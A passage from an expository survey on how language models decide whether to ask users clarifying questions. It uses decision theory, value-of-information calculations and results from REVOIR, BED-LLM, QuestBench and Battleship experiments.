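rounded up. If w is 4 square metres, one coat takes 0.68 of a tin and two coats take 1.37, so the user needs one tin or two. Changing w to anything between 2 and 8 leaves both answers the same. The model should therefore ask about the number of coats but not about the windows.

A reply can make another fact important. If the user wants three coats, the room needs 2.05 tins when w is 4, which rounds up to three, but 1.95 tins when w is 6, which rounds up to two. The model should therefore repeat the test after each reply. Changing one fact at a time can also miss assumptions that matter only in combination.

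When a problem is difficult but includes every fact needed to solve it, the model finds those facts in the second step and has nothing to vary. It then has no reason to ask the user anything, however uncertain it is about the answer. The test also shows that the model doesn't need to ask for the shop's original price, since trying £50 and £200 gives the same percentage fall.

*LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks to test agents, rates each removable piece by how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A model could use the same two ratings to choose which facts to vary, concentrating on those that are critical and hard to guess. An agent can also be blocked by its environment, such as by a missing password or a broken tool, and may then need help even though the request is clear.

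The first step is the weakest, because a model can't vary an assumption it hasn't noticed. The agents in *AM-Bench* that finished their tasks while breaking a missing constraint might well have left that constraint off the list. For long tasks, it may help a model to go through fixed headings, such as the goal, constraints, inputs and context, the four kinds of information that LHAW removes.

### The cost of false alarms

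A detector with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms if most requests are complete. Let r be the share of requests that are incomplete, D the share of those that the detector flags and F the share of complete requests that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

The Qwen2.5 version of Judge-Then-Solve abstained on 88.5% of incomplete problems and 7.6% of complete ones. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were incomplete, it would abstain correctly on about 88 and needlessly on about 68, so about 44% of its abstentions would be mistakes.

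Under the same assumption, the trained version of Qwen3 30B would catch about 72 gaps with 48 false alarms, and the prompted version about 66 gaps with 11 false alarms. Training would therefore catch six or seven more gaps but cause about 37 more needless abstentions. Gu and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile where an unsupported answer could do serious harm, as in medicine. For everyday requests, many users would probably prefer the prompt.

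The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. Replying "I don't know" to a complete problem deprives the user of an answer, while asking a needless question delays the answer briefly. Running the stepwise test only uses tokens. It therefore makes sense to run the test after a weak signal, such as a burst of hedging, and to ask the user only if the test finds a fact that changes the response.

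Suppose the system ran a second check on everything the Qwen2.5 version flagged, and that this check dismissed three-quarters of the false alarms but also one-tenth of the real gaps. About 80 correct alarms and 17 false ones would remain, and the share of alarms that were false would fall from 44% to 18%. The second check can't recover the 11 or 12 gaps that the first one missed. If the second check takes little enough compute, the system could lower the first check's threshold to catch more of them, or run the second check on every request where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

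## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

Even when a missing fact would change the response, the improvement may be too small to justify making the user read a question, find the answer and reply. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines the value of information as the expected gain in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. A question is worth asking when this value exceeds the effort it requires from the user. Further thought can be weighed in the same way, so a model can directly compare thinking longer, asking the user and acting now.

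### The value of an answer

The standard way to calculate what information is worth goes back to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Howard considered a company bidding for a contract and worked out how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid.

For an assistant, the unknown is what the user means. Let θ be one possible meaning, b(θ) the probability the model gives it, and U(θ, a) the payoff from action a if the user means θ. The probabilities together make up the model's belief, b. The expected payoff of an action is

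EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

and the best the model can expect if it acts now is the highest of these:

V(b) = maxₐ EU(a | b)

Now suppose the model can ask a question q. The reply will be y with probability p(y), and the model will then hold a new belief, b_y, and choose the action that is best under it. The value of information is the average payoff after a reply, less the payoff from acting now:

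VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

If the question costs the user c, it is worth asking when VoI(q) − c is above zero.

Suppose that in the earlier request for "the first-quarter report", the prompt makes the fiscal quarter 70% likely and the calendar quarter 30% likely. A correct report is worth 10 points to the user and a wrong one is worth 0. Even with the right quarter, the model makes a mistake in the figures 20% of the time. A fiscal report is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 points on average and a calendar report 2.4, so V(b) is 5.6. After a clear reply, the report would cover the right quarter and be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. The value of information is therefore 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 points. If the interruption is as bad for the user as losing 1 point, asking is better by 1.4 points.

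### Why a free answer cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Before costs, the value of information is never negative for a reasoner with coherent probabilities that always picks the best action. Whatever action looks best now, the reasoner could still take it after hearing the reply. It can therefore do at least as well on average, and it does better if some possible reply would lead it to act differently. In symbols,

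Σ p(y) maxₐ EU(a | b_y) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(y) EU(a | b_y) = maxₐ EU(a | b)

On the left side, the reasoner can choose a different action for each reply, while in the middle it must choose one action for all of them. The equality on the right holds because an ideal reasoner's updated beliefs, averaged over the possible replies, equal its present belief.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out this proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces the idea to unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. It also spells out the proof's assumptions, one of which is that gathering the information changes nothing else. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it and so uses it up. Asking a user a question can break the same assumption, for example if the last seat on a flight sells while the agent waits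 for an answer.

The proof also covers belief changes that come from thinking alone, provided the reasoner's current probability for an answer equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards. This means it can't expect to become more confident of a particular answer. Language models don't reliably meet this condition. For example, gpt-oss-20b's confidence in a date rose without any new evidence.

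A model also tends to write a new response after each reply instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend the result to this case. Suppose payoffs span a range D, the model writes K independent drafts, and each has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best possible response. If the model then picks the best draft, its expected shortfall is at most

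ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

With a 10-point range, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the limit is 3.35 points for one draft and about 0.76 for three. The reply about the quarter improves the best possible outcome by a few points, so it is guaranteed to help with three drafts but not with one.

### The value of more thought

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to computation since the 1960s. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits J. E. Matheson with noting in 1968 that a program could choose its computations by how much they should improve its decision. Good independently suggested using the idea to control the search in computer chess.

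The definition now in use comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. If the model takes only one more step of thought before acting, this becomes

VoC = E[U(a′) − U(a)] − k

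where a is the action it would take now, a′ is the one it would take after thinking, and k is the cost of the thought. Subtracting the cost separately is a simplification. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) notes that it holds only under certain assumptions. It would fail, for instance, if a delay did more harm to some actions than to others.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats the value of computation as a special case of the value of information. Someone deciding whether a large number is prime already has all the facts, but doing the calculation can still improve the decision.

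In the report example, suppose we deduct 0.2 points for checking the figures, and checking raises the chance of getting them right from 80% to 95%. The check helps only if the model has the right quarter, so it adds 0.7 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.05 points, or 0.85 after the deduction.

### Thinking and asking on one scale

The model has four options, since it can also ask and then check its work.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
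|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 | 5.6 |
| Think, then act | 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 | 6.45 |
| Ask, then act | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7.0 |
| Ask, think, then act | 0.95 × 10 − 1 − 0.2 | 8.3 |

Thinking adds 1.3 points once the model has asked and knows the quarter, but only 0.85 while it is guessing, because careful work on the wrong report is wasted. Asking adds a net 1.85 points if the model will check its work, compared with 1.4 if it won't. A more skilful model therefore gains more from asking, unless its skill also helps it guess what the user means.

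It is slightly better for the model to ask before it checks a fiscal report. If it checks first, there is a 30% chance that it will have to repeat the work for the other quarter. This raises the average deduction for thinking from 0.2 to 0.26 and lowers the total from 8.3 to 8.24. The loss would be much larger if the model had to do an hour of research instead of a quick check.

Let π be the probability of the likelier reading, s the chance of carrying out the task correctly and R the payoff for success. If a reply would settle the reading, asking pays when

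(1 − π)sR > c

If the model thinks whether or not it asks, s is 0.95, so it should ask when π is below 1 − 1/9.5, or about 0.89. Above that, it is sure enough of the user's meaning that the question isn't worth asking.

This cutoff rises with the stakes. If a correct report were worth only 2 points, the cutoff would fall to about 0.47. The likelier of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model should never ask. Now suppose a correct report is worth 10 points again, but the model will email it to investors, and sending a report on the wrong quarter would do 20 points of damage. Asking is then worthwhile when (1 − π)(9.5 + 20) is more than 1, so when π is below about 0.97. A model that asked whenever it was less than 90% sure would ask too often in the first case and too rarely in the second.

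### A procedure for language models

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned the formulas into a procedure that a language model can follow without further training. The procedure starts with lists of possible intentions and actions, the payoffs, and the cost of a question.

1. The model states a probability for each possible intention.
2. The program works out the expected payoff of the best action under these probabilities.
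3. The model suggests a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intention would reply. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the chance of each reply.
5. The model reads the conversation with each imagined reply added and states new probabilities. The program finds the best expected payoff under each set and averages them.
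6. The program subtracts the payoff from acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it, updates its probabilities with the real reply and starts again. Otherwise, or when it reaches a limit on questions, it acts.

The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both long superseded, on four tasks. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, for a payoff of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 conditions from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a payoff of 10. In the third, it saw a traveller's choices over five rounds and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details removed, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

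They compared the procedure with four alternatives. One never asked, another asked a fixed number of questions, a third told the model to ask when unsure, and the fourth asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. For each method with an adjustable setting, they tried several settings and used the best result in the comparison.

By the paper's own count, the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count apparently treats small losses as ties, since the detailed results include scores of 14.14 against 14.40 on the guessing tasks and 0.52 against 0.54 on shopping. The procedure's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a threshold tuned for each task, but it does require the payoffs and the cost of a question as inputs, which a confidence threshold does not.

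The next table shows how Gemini's results on the two guessing tasks changed as the penalty for each question increased. The scores appear to be totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, in which case a player who got everything right without asking any questions would score 20.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
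| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was never to ask. A model with accurate estimates would do at least as well on average, because it would ask only when it expected the benefit to exceed the cost. The negative score suggests that Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help.

One pair of conversations shows how the stakes affect the number of questions. Each question cost 0.05 in both. In the animal game, the procedure stopped after eight questions and the model correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions and produced the same answer. In the diagnosis, the model was wrongly 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The procedure estimated the value of another question at 0.70, so it continued, and it reached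 the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it makes such a difference.

### Acting and waiting for a correction

Most requests don't come with a list of possible meanings, unlike an animal game with 100 listed answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed their system, REVOIR, for these open-ended requests. At each turn in a conversation about an ambiguous factual question, the model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as its belief about what the user means.

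The model then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each of the five intentions would reply, revises its belief, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply. The value of asking a question is the average of these estimates minus the burden on the user. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of answering straight away.

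Answering can also give the model information, because a user who gets a wrong answer may correct it. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intention.

In the report example, that chance is 0.3. Suppose the user always notices a report on the wrong quarter and says so, and let m be the cost to the user of reading the wrong report and correcting it. If the model checks its figures each time, acting first is worth

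0.7 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 9.5 − 0.2 × 1.3 − 0.3m = 9.24 − 0.3m

Asking first is worth 8.3, so acting first is better when m is below about 3.1 points. Acting first can be better even if a correction is up to three times as burdensome as answering a question, because the user has to make a correction only 30% of the time. Acting first would therefore often be better for a short answer, but not for a long research report or an email to investors.

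In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when a simulated user could correct its answer. With a generous allowance for message length, it asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. A version that chose questions by expected information gain, meaning how much they should reduce uncertainty, went only from 8.2 questions to 7.8. With the tightest allowance, REVOIR still asked fewer questions when it could be corrected, but its questions and corrections together slightly outnumbered the questions it asked when its answer was final.

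### Results on household tasks

The same researchers tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of cooking tasks in a simulated home with more than 230 objects. The agent must prepare something like an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the result satisfies. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the other methods learned from one group of users, called "familiar" here, and were then tested on both that group and new users.

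| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason before each action | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

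With examples, REVOIR met 56% to 59% of preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which met 43% to 44%. The agent that knew every preference still failed to meet a third of them, so planning and carrying out the task caused much of the remaining failure.

The examples in REVOIR's prompt were the complete preference profiles of the familiar users. When REVOIR served one of these users, it might therefore have needed only a question or two to recognize which profile was theirs. The 56.0% for new users is the fairer figure, although it varied more across the four test splits, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

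REVOIR's results also depended heavily on how it stored its belief. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version compared whole sets of preferences, and without examples it met only 33% to 35% of preferences, about as many as ordinary prompting. The value-of-information calculation evidently produces good questions only when the belief is detailed enough to show which preference is uncertain.

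### When the probabilities are wrong

Both systems use probabilities that a language model gives in its output, and these can be badly off. Dong and colleagues found that stated probabilities matched actual accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnoses, where the stakes were higher.

Overconfidence can lose more points than underconfidence. Suppose the model assigns the fiscal quarter a probability of 95% when the true figure is 70%. A reply then appears to be worth 0.05 × 9.5, or about 0.48 points, so the model doesn't ask and loses 1.85 points on average. If it instead assigns 70% when the true figure is 95%, it asks a needless question and loses about 0.53 points. In this example, a developer who can't correct the model's confidence should prefer underconfidence.

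Errors in the imagined updates can be just as harmful. For example, asking whether the user wants a PDF reveals nothing about the fiscal quarter. But if the model predicts it would be 90% sure of the quarter after either reply, the calculation values the question at 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.7 × 9.5 = 1.9 points. A developer can check for this error by averaging the updated probabilities over the imagined replies. The average should be close to the original 70%, but here it is 90%.

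### Looking only one question ahead

Both systems calculate a question's value as if the model would act straight after the reply, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room for Ana and Ben if they will be in the same city, or a video call if they won't. Each is equally likely to be in London or Paris. The right booking earns 10 points, the wrong one earns none, and each question subtracts 1.

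If the agent books now, it can expect 5 points. Learning where Ana will be doesn't help, because Ben is still equally likely to be in either city, so the agent would expect 5 − 1 = 4 points. A system that looks one question ahead will therefore book without asking. Asking about both people would give 10 − 2 = 8 points, and asking whether they will be in the same city would give 10 − 1 = 9.

Hay and colleagues prove that, given correct probabilities, this kind of error goes in only one direction. Whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best strategy would also continue. But the rule may stop too early, because it often takes several results to change a decision. The same mathematics applies to questions, so if the probabilities are sound, a developer can trust the rule more when it favours asking than when it favours stopping.

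They also prove that the best strategy's expected number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the report example, a model that checks its work would gain 2.85 points from knowing the quarter for certain. If each question costs 1 point, the best strategy would ask fewer than three on average.

The one-step assumption can work well despite its flaws. Russell and Wefald call it "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but their Othello-playing program relied on it and clearly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

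REVOIR may have stopped asking questions too early on the household tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where meeting every preference scores 1, yet REVOIR asked only about two questions. More questions wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the agent that asked 22 did worse than REVOIR with examples. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted and suggest looking several steps ahead, which would take more computation.

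### Putting a price on the user's attention

Neither system measures the burden a question places on the user. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is the first or the tenth. On factual questions, REVOIR applies no penalty to messages within a word limit and an increasing penalty beyond it. In the main tests, the limit was 100 words per message. REVOIR could therefore penalize a long question that is easy to answer, but would not penalize a short one that sends the user looking through old contracts.

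A rough estimate of a question's burden on the user is often good enough. In the report example, asking is the better choice whenever that burden is below 2.85 points. If a point stands for five minutes of the user's time, the model should ask unless the question would take more than about 14 minutes, so it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is one minute or five. A precise estimate matters more when the model is already fairly sure of the user's meaning or the task is worth little.

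The user may also not give a useful reply. If there is a 20% chance that the user will say "whatever you think is right", the expected gain falls from 2.85 to 2.28 points, still well above the cost of 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users who brushed off 20% of its questions in this way, although its own predictions didn't allow for that. With both Llama models, its final answers were still the most accurate of the methods tested. They have not tested it with real users, who may also get annoyed and stop replying.

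### The cost of the calculation

Working out the value of a question takes computation. With five questions and five possible intentions, REVOIR has to simulate 25 replies at each turn. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B used about 10,600 tokens per conversation with REVOIR's tightest allowance, compared with 2,600 when it was simply prompted to reason and then ask or answer. The answers were about equally good, but REVOIR asked 1.9 questions instead of 3.8, so it used about 8,000 extra tokens to save the user about two questions. With a model this small, those tokens cost well under a cent, so this looks worthwhile. A large model with long reasoning traces could make the calculation much more expensive, and the user would also have to wait for it.

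Deciding how carefully to estimate a question's value raises the same problem again, so a program could go on reasoning about its reasoning indefinitely. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found that programs that choose which measurements to take before acting can limit this reasoning by using rough estimates of the value of information. These estimates saved a great deal of computation and made the final decisions only slightly worse.

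The report example suggests why. If the likelier reading has a probability of 0.7, the short formula (1 − π)sR values the question at 2.85 points, against a cost of 1, and no reasonable refinement would reverse the decision to ask. At a probability of 0.88, the value is 1.14, and a more careful estimate might well fall below 1. But if 1.14 is right, a model that wrongly decides not to ask loses only 0.14 points, less than the 0.2 that another round of thought would cost.

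## Choosing which question to ask

A model that has decided to ask the user a question usually has several to choose from, and some will help far more than others. Researchers have mostly borrowed their selection methods from two older fields, active learning and Bayesian experimental design. These methods typically pick the question expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most. This works well when the whole task is to identify the user's intention, as in a guessing game, but in other tasks a question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the result.

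### From experiments to conversations

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people label. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 unlabelled emails and someone is willing to label 100 of them. A random selection would mostly contain emails the filter already classifies correctly. An active learner selects the emails it is unsure of, retrains on their labels and then selects more.

Bayesian experimental design uses probability to choose between experiments. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of the information from an experiment in 1956, and in 1992 David MacKay used measures of this kind to select training data. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply the framework to language models. Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as the user's intention, x a question and y the reply. The best question has the highest expected utility:

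x* = argmaxₓ E[U(θ, y, x)]

The designer is free to choose the utility U. The most common choice leads to the expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy from hearing the reply:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | y, x)

An equivalent formula starts from the reply:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, x)

The first term measures how unpredictable the reply is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would be given the user's intention. A question yields the most information when the model can't predict the reply now but could if it were given the user's intention.

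The cycle of choosing a question, hearing the reply and updating the belief carries over to a conversation, as does the assumption that getting replies is the demanding part. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) treats the computation needed to choose a question as negligible compared with the burden of getting an answer.

Other features of active learning don't apply to language models. An active learner usually has a fixed pool of examples and a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model has to come up with both the questions and the user's possible intentions. The model also reads each reply as part of the conversation instead of retraining on it, and may then make guesses that contradict it. A label can improve thousands of later predictions, but a reply about one report may help only with that report.

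### Two questions worth one bit each

Suppose a user asks for the first-quarter report. The user may want the fiscal or the calendar quarter, and may want the report for the board or for the auditors. If the model considers all four combinations equally likely, the entropy over the user's intentions is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even though the company gives the board and the auditors the same report.

The model could ask "Do you mean July to September?" or "Is this for the board?" Whichever it asks, the reply would leave two equally likely intentions, or 1 bit of entropy. If a report on the right quarter is worth 10 points and a report on the wrong quarter is worth 0, acting without asking is worth 5 points on average.

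| Question | Information gain | Expected payoff after the reply | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean July to September?" | 1 bit | 10 | 5 |
| "Is this for the board?" | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |

If we subtract 1 point for each interruption, the first question leaves the user 4 points better off and the second leaves them 1 point worse off.

One remedy is to measure uncertainty about the report instead of the intention. Then the question about the board gains 0 bits, because only two reports are possible. But this doesn't account for how much each difference matters. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer blue or green charts, and the right colour is worth 0.1 points. The colour changes the report, so asking about it gains 1 bit, the same as asking about the quarter, but asking is worth only 0.05 points on average.

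Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show exactly how the two criteria are related. Suppose the payoff for acting is log b(θ), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the user's true intention. The expected payoff is then

Σ b(θ) log b(θ) = −H(b)

and, before costs, the gain from asking is the expected fall in entropy. Information gain is therefore the value of a question to someone who cares only about how confidently the model identifies the intention. It has the practical advantage that nobody needs to specify payoffs.

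### Naming the missing fact

Before a model can compare questions, it has to recognize which facts would help at all. QuestBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, tests this with problems that lack exactly one fact. Since a single reply is enough to solve each problem, there is a definite right question, or sometimes several. The problems come from four domains:

- In the logic problems, the model reads rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and has to decide whether Alice has some other trait. It can ask about one trait.
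- In the planning problems, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing exactly how they start out. It might need to ask whether block d is on block b.
- The word problems are primary-school mathematics with one quantity missing.
- The equation problems are mathematics problems of the same kind, written as variables and equations.

The planning set also contains problems where the model doesn't know the full starting position but the shortest plan is the same in every case. The right choice for these problems is "No questions needed", so a model that asks about every uncertainty will get them wrong.

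The table shows how often five models chose correctly without examples or an added instruction to reason.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1% | 19.8% | 48.3% | 77.8% |

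The low scores are mostly better than chance. Random guessing would take about 6 tries on average to find a right question in a logic problem, and 18 or 19 in a planning problem. But an ordinary search program, searching up to ten steps deep, found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

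Solving a complete problem and identifying the fact missing from an incomplete one turned out to be different skills. When told to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 69.5% of the complete planning problems but chose the right question for only 34.0% of the incomplete ones. Its score rose only to 43.4% when Li and colleagues counted just the problems it had solved in a complete version.

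On the logic problems, the same restriction raised Claude's score only from 36.8% to 37.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the restriction removed just 18 of the 1,150 problems. A problem stayed in if a model answered just one completed version correctly, which it could often do by luck because the answer was yes or no.

Li and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how well models recognized incomplete problems and how well they chose the missing fact. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 across the four domains.

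### Listing what the user might mean

The simplest method is to tell a model to ask questions and let it choose which ones. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) is an early example. According to Kobalczyk and colleagues, it showed that such a dialogue can be more informative and take less effort than having users refine their own prompts. The questions often raised points the users hadn't anticipated.

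*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) was an early attempt to choose questions by calculation. It started from a restricted set of possible answers and looked for questions that would narrow them down. Choudhury and colleagues point out that it assumed each possible answer would fully determine the user's reply.

Later methods, including REVOIR, have the model write its own list of possibilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model write a set of candidate solutions and several possible questions. They tested this method on a ten-round version of 20 Questions, in which one model picks an animal and another asks yes-or-no questions to guess it. At each turn, the guesser listed 20 animals that fitted the replies so far.

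Giving the 20 animals equal weight worked better than using the model's own probabilities. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked ten guesses, and the result was scored from 10, if the right animal came first, down to 0, if it was missing. The average score was 6.2 with equal weights and 4.1 with the model's probabilities. Telling the model to write an informative question, with no calculation, gave 4.9, so calculating with the model's biased probabilities was worse than not calculating at all.

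Models also list candidates that earlier replies have ruled out. BED-LLM therefore has the model check every candidate against every reply so far and discard those that don't fit. It also prompts for varied candidates and weights the remaining ones equally. Without these steps, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals in 20 Questions fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved with ordinary prompting.

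In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) used a task where ordinary code can produce the list of candidates. In their version of Battleship, a captain tries to sink ships on an 8-by-8 grid and can ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. A program samples arrangements of ships that fit the squares revealed so far. After each reply, it lowers the weight of arrangements that would have led to the opposite reply. The sampling avoids impossible candidates, but nobody can write a similar program to generate everything a user might want from a report.

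### Predicting the replies

Kobalczyk and colleagues predict the user's replies by having the model answer its own questions about every candidate. A question whose answers split the 20 animals ten to ten yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them eighteen to two yields only 0.47 bits. If the candidates have equal weights and the replies are certain, the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the candidates most evenly.

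If a question has n equally likely replies, the user's reply provides log₂ n bits of information, so open questions can be more informative than yes-or-no questions. But a model that only maximized this information would list every possible solution and ask the user to pick one, which would give the user a lot to read.

When the candidates are programs, the system can run them to see exactly what each one returns. One programming task asks for a function that removes all elements occurring more than once from a list. For the input [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], some programs might return [3] and others [4, 3, 5], depending on whether they keep one copy of each duplicate. Asking the user what the function should return for this input would show which kind of program they want. Asking about [1, 2, 3] would not help, since both kinds return it unchanged.

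People's replies are less predictable than a program's output. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about an unidentified celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the answer to whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal has 0.89. But even given the celebrity's identity, the model usually couldn't predict their taste in metal. Subtracting the entropy that would remain leaves 0.80 bits for the first question and 0.01 for the second.

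*Uncertainty of Thoughts* and several similar methods leave out this subtraction. When GPT-4o had to identify celebrities using BED-LLM, it succeeded 86% of the time with the subtraction and 64% of the time when BED-LLM used only the entropy of the reply.

Grand and colleagues allow for mistaken replies instead. They translate each question into a Python program and run it on every sampled board. If p is the resulting probability of a yes and ε is the chance that the partner gives the wrong reply, then

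EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. With ε = 0.1, even a perfectly balanced question gains at most 0.53 bits.

Language models can also make mistakes when they simulate replies. When GPT-4o played the partner, it correctly answered 72.8% of simple questions about the board but only 60.4% of those that depended on the earlier conversation. Across 15 models, having the model reason and then write a program raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points. A method that relies on a model's direct answers would therefore misjudge some questions.

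Kobalczyk and colleagues count roughly 125 model calls per turn for their method with 20 candidates and 5 questions, compared with one for writing a question directly. Training can move much of this work out of the conversation. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain as a training reward.

### How much better questions helped

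Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and a language model answering the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target.

| Way of choosing questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reason first, then write a question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Pick the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
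| Judge which of BED-LLM's candidate questions is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Reasoning before each question helped, but calculating the information gain helped more. BED-LLM also came first in every category with the other five models, and it kept its lead when a different model answered the questions. But GPT-4o and the other five models are not reasoning models, and a model trained to reason might do more of this calculation in its trace.

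The programming results are closer to ordinary work. Kobalczyk and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 47 competition problems and let it ask about four test cases, with a correct program supplying the answers. Before it asked anything, about 35% of its programs were correct. After four yes-or-no questions, 62.9% were correct if the model wrote the questions without a selection step, and 75.3% if the system chose them by information gain. When the questions asked for the expected output instead, the figures were 75.1% and 87.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from the answers serving as worked examples, which can help even when a task is clear.

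On a set of easier programming problems, choosing yes-or-no questions by information gain raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 14.8 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 1.9. Stronger models may need less help choosing questions, or GPT-4o-mini may have had less room to improve on these problems.

Experiments with the game Battleship show that a good question is of little use to a model that can't act on the answer. Grand and colleagues scored targeting from 0 to 1, rewarding players for hitting ships and for not wasting shots. Choosing questions by information gain almost eliminated redundant questions, which had made up 18.5% of those asked by Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta. But the targeting scores of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o rose by only 0.02 to 0.03.

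Llama improved most when the program also used the sampled boards to decide where to shoot and whether to ask. Its score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5 scored 0.72 unaided and did not benefit significantly from calculated questions or shots.

Information gain doesn't reflect this problem because it measures what an ideal reasoner would learn from a reply. The value of information can account for it if the calculation uses the action the model would actually take after the reply.

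### A direct test of the two criteria

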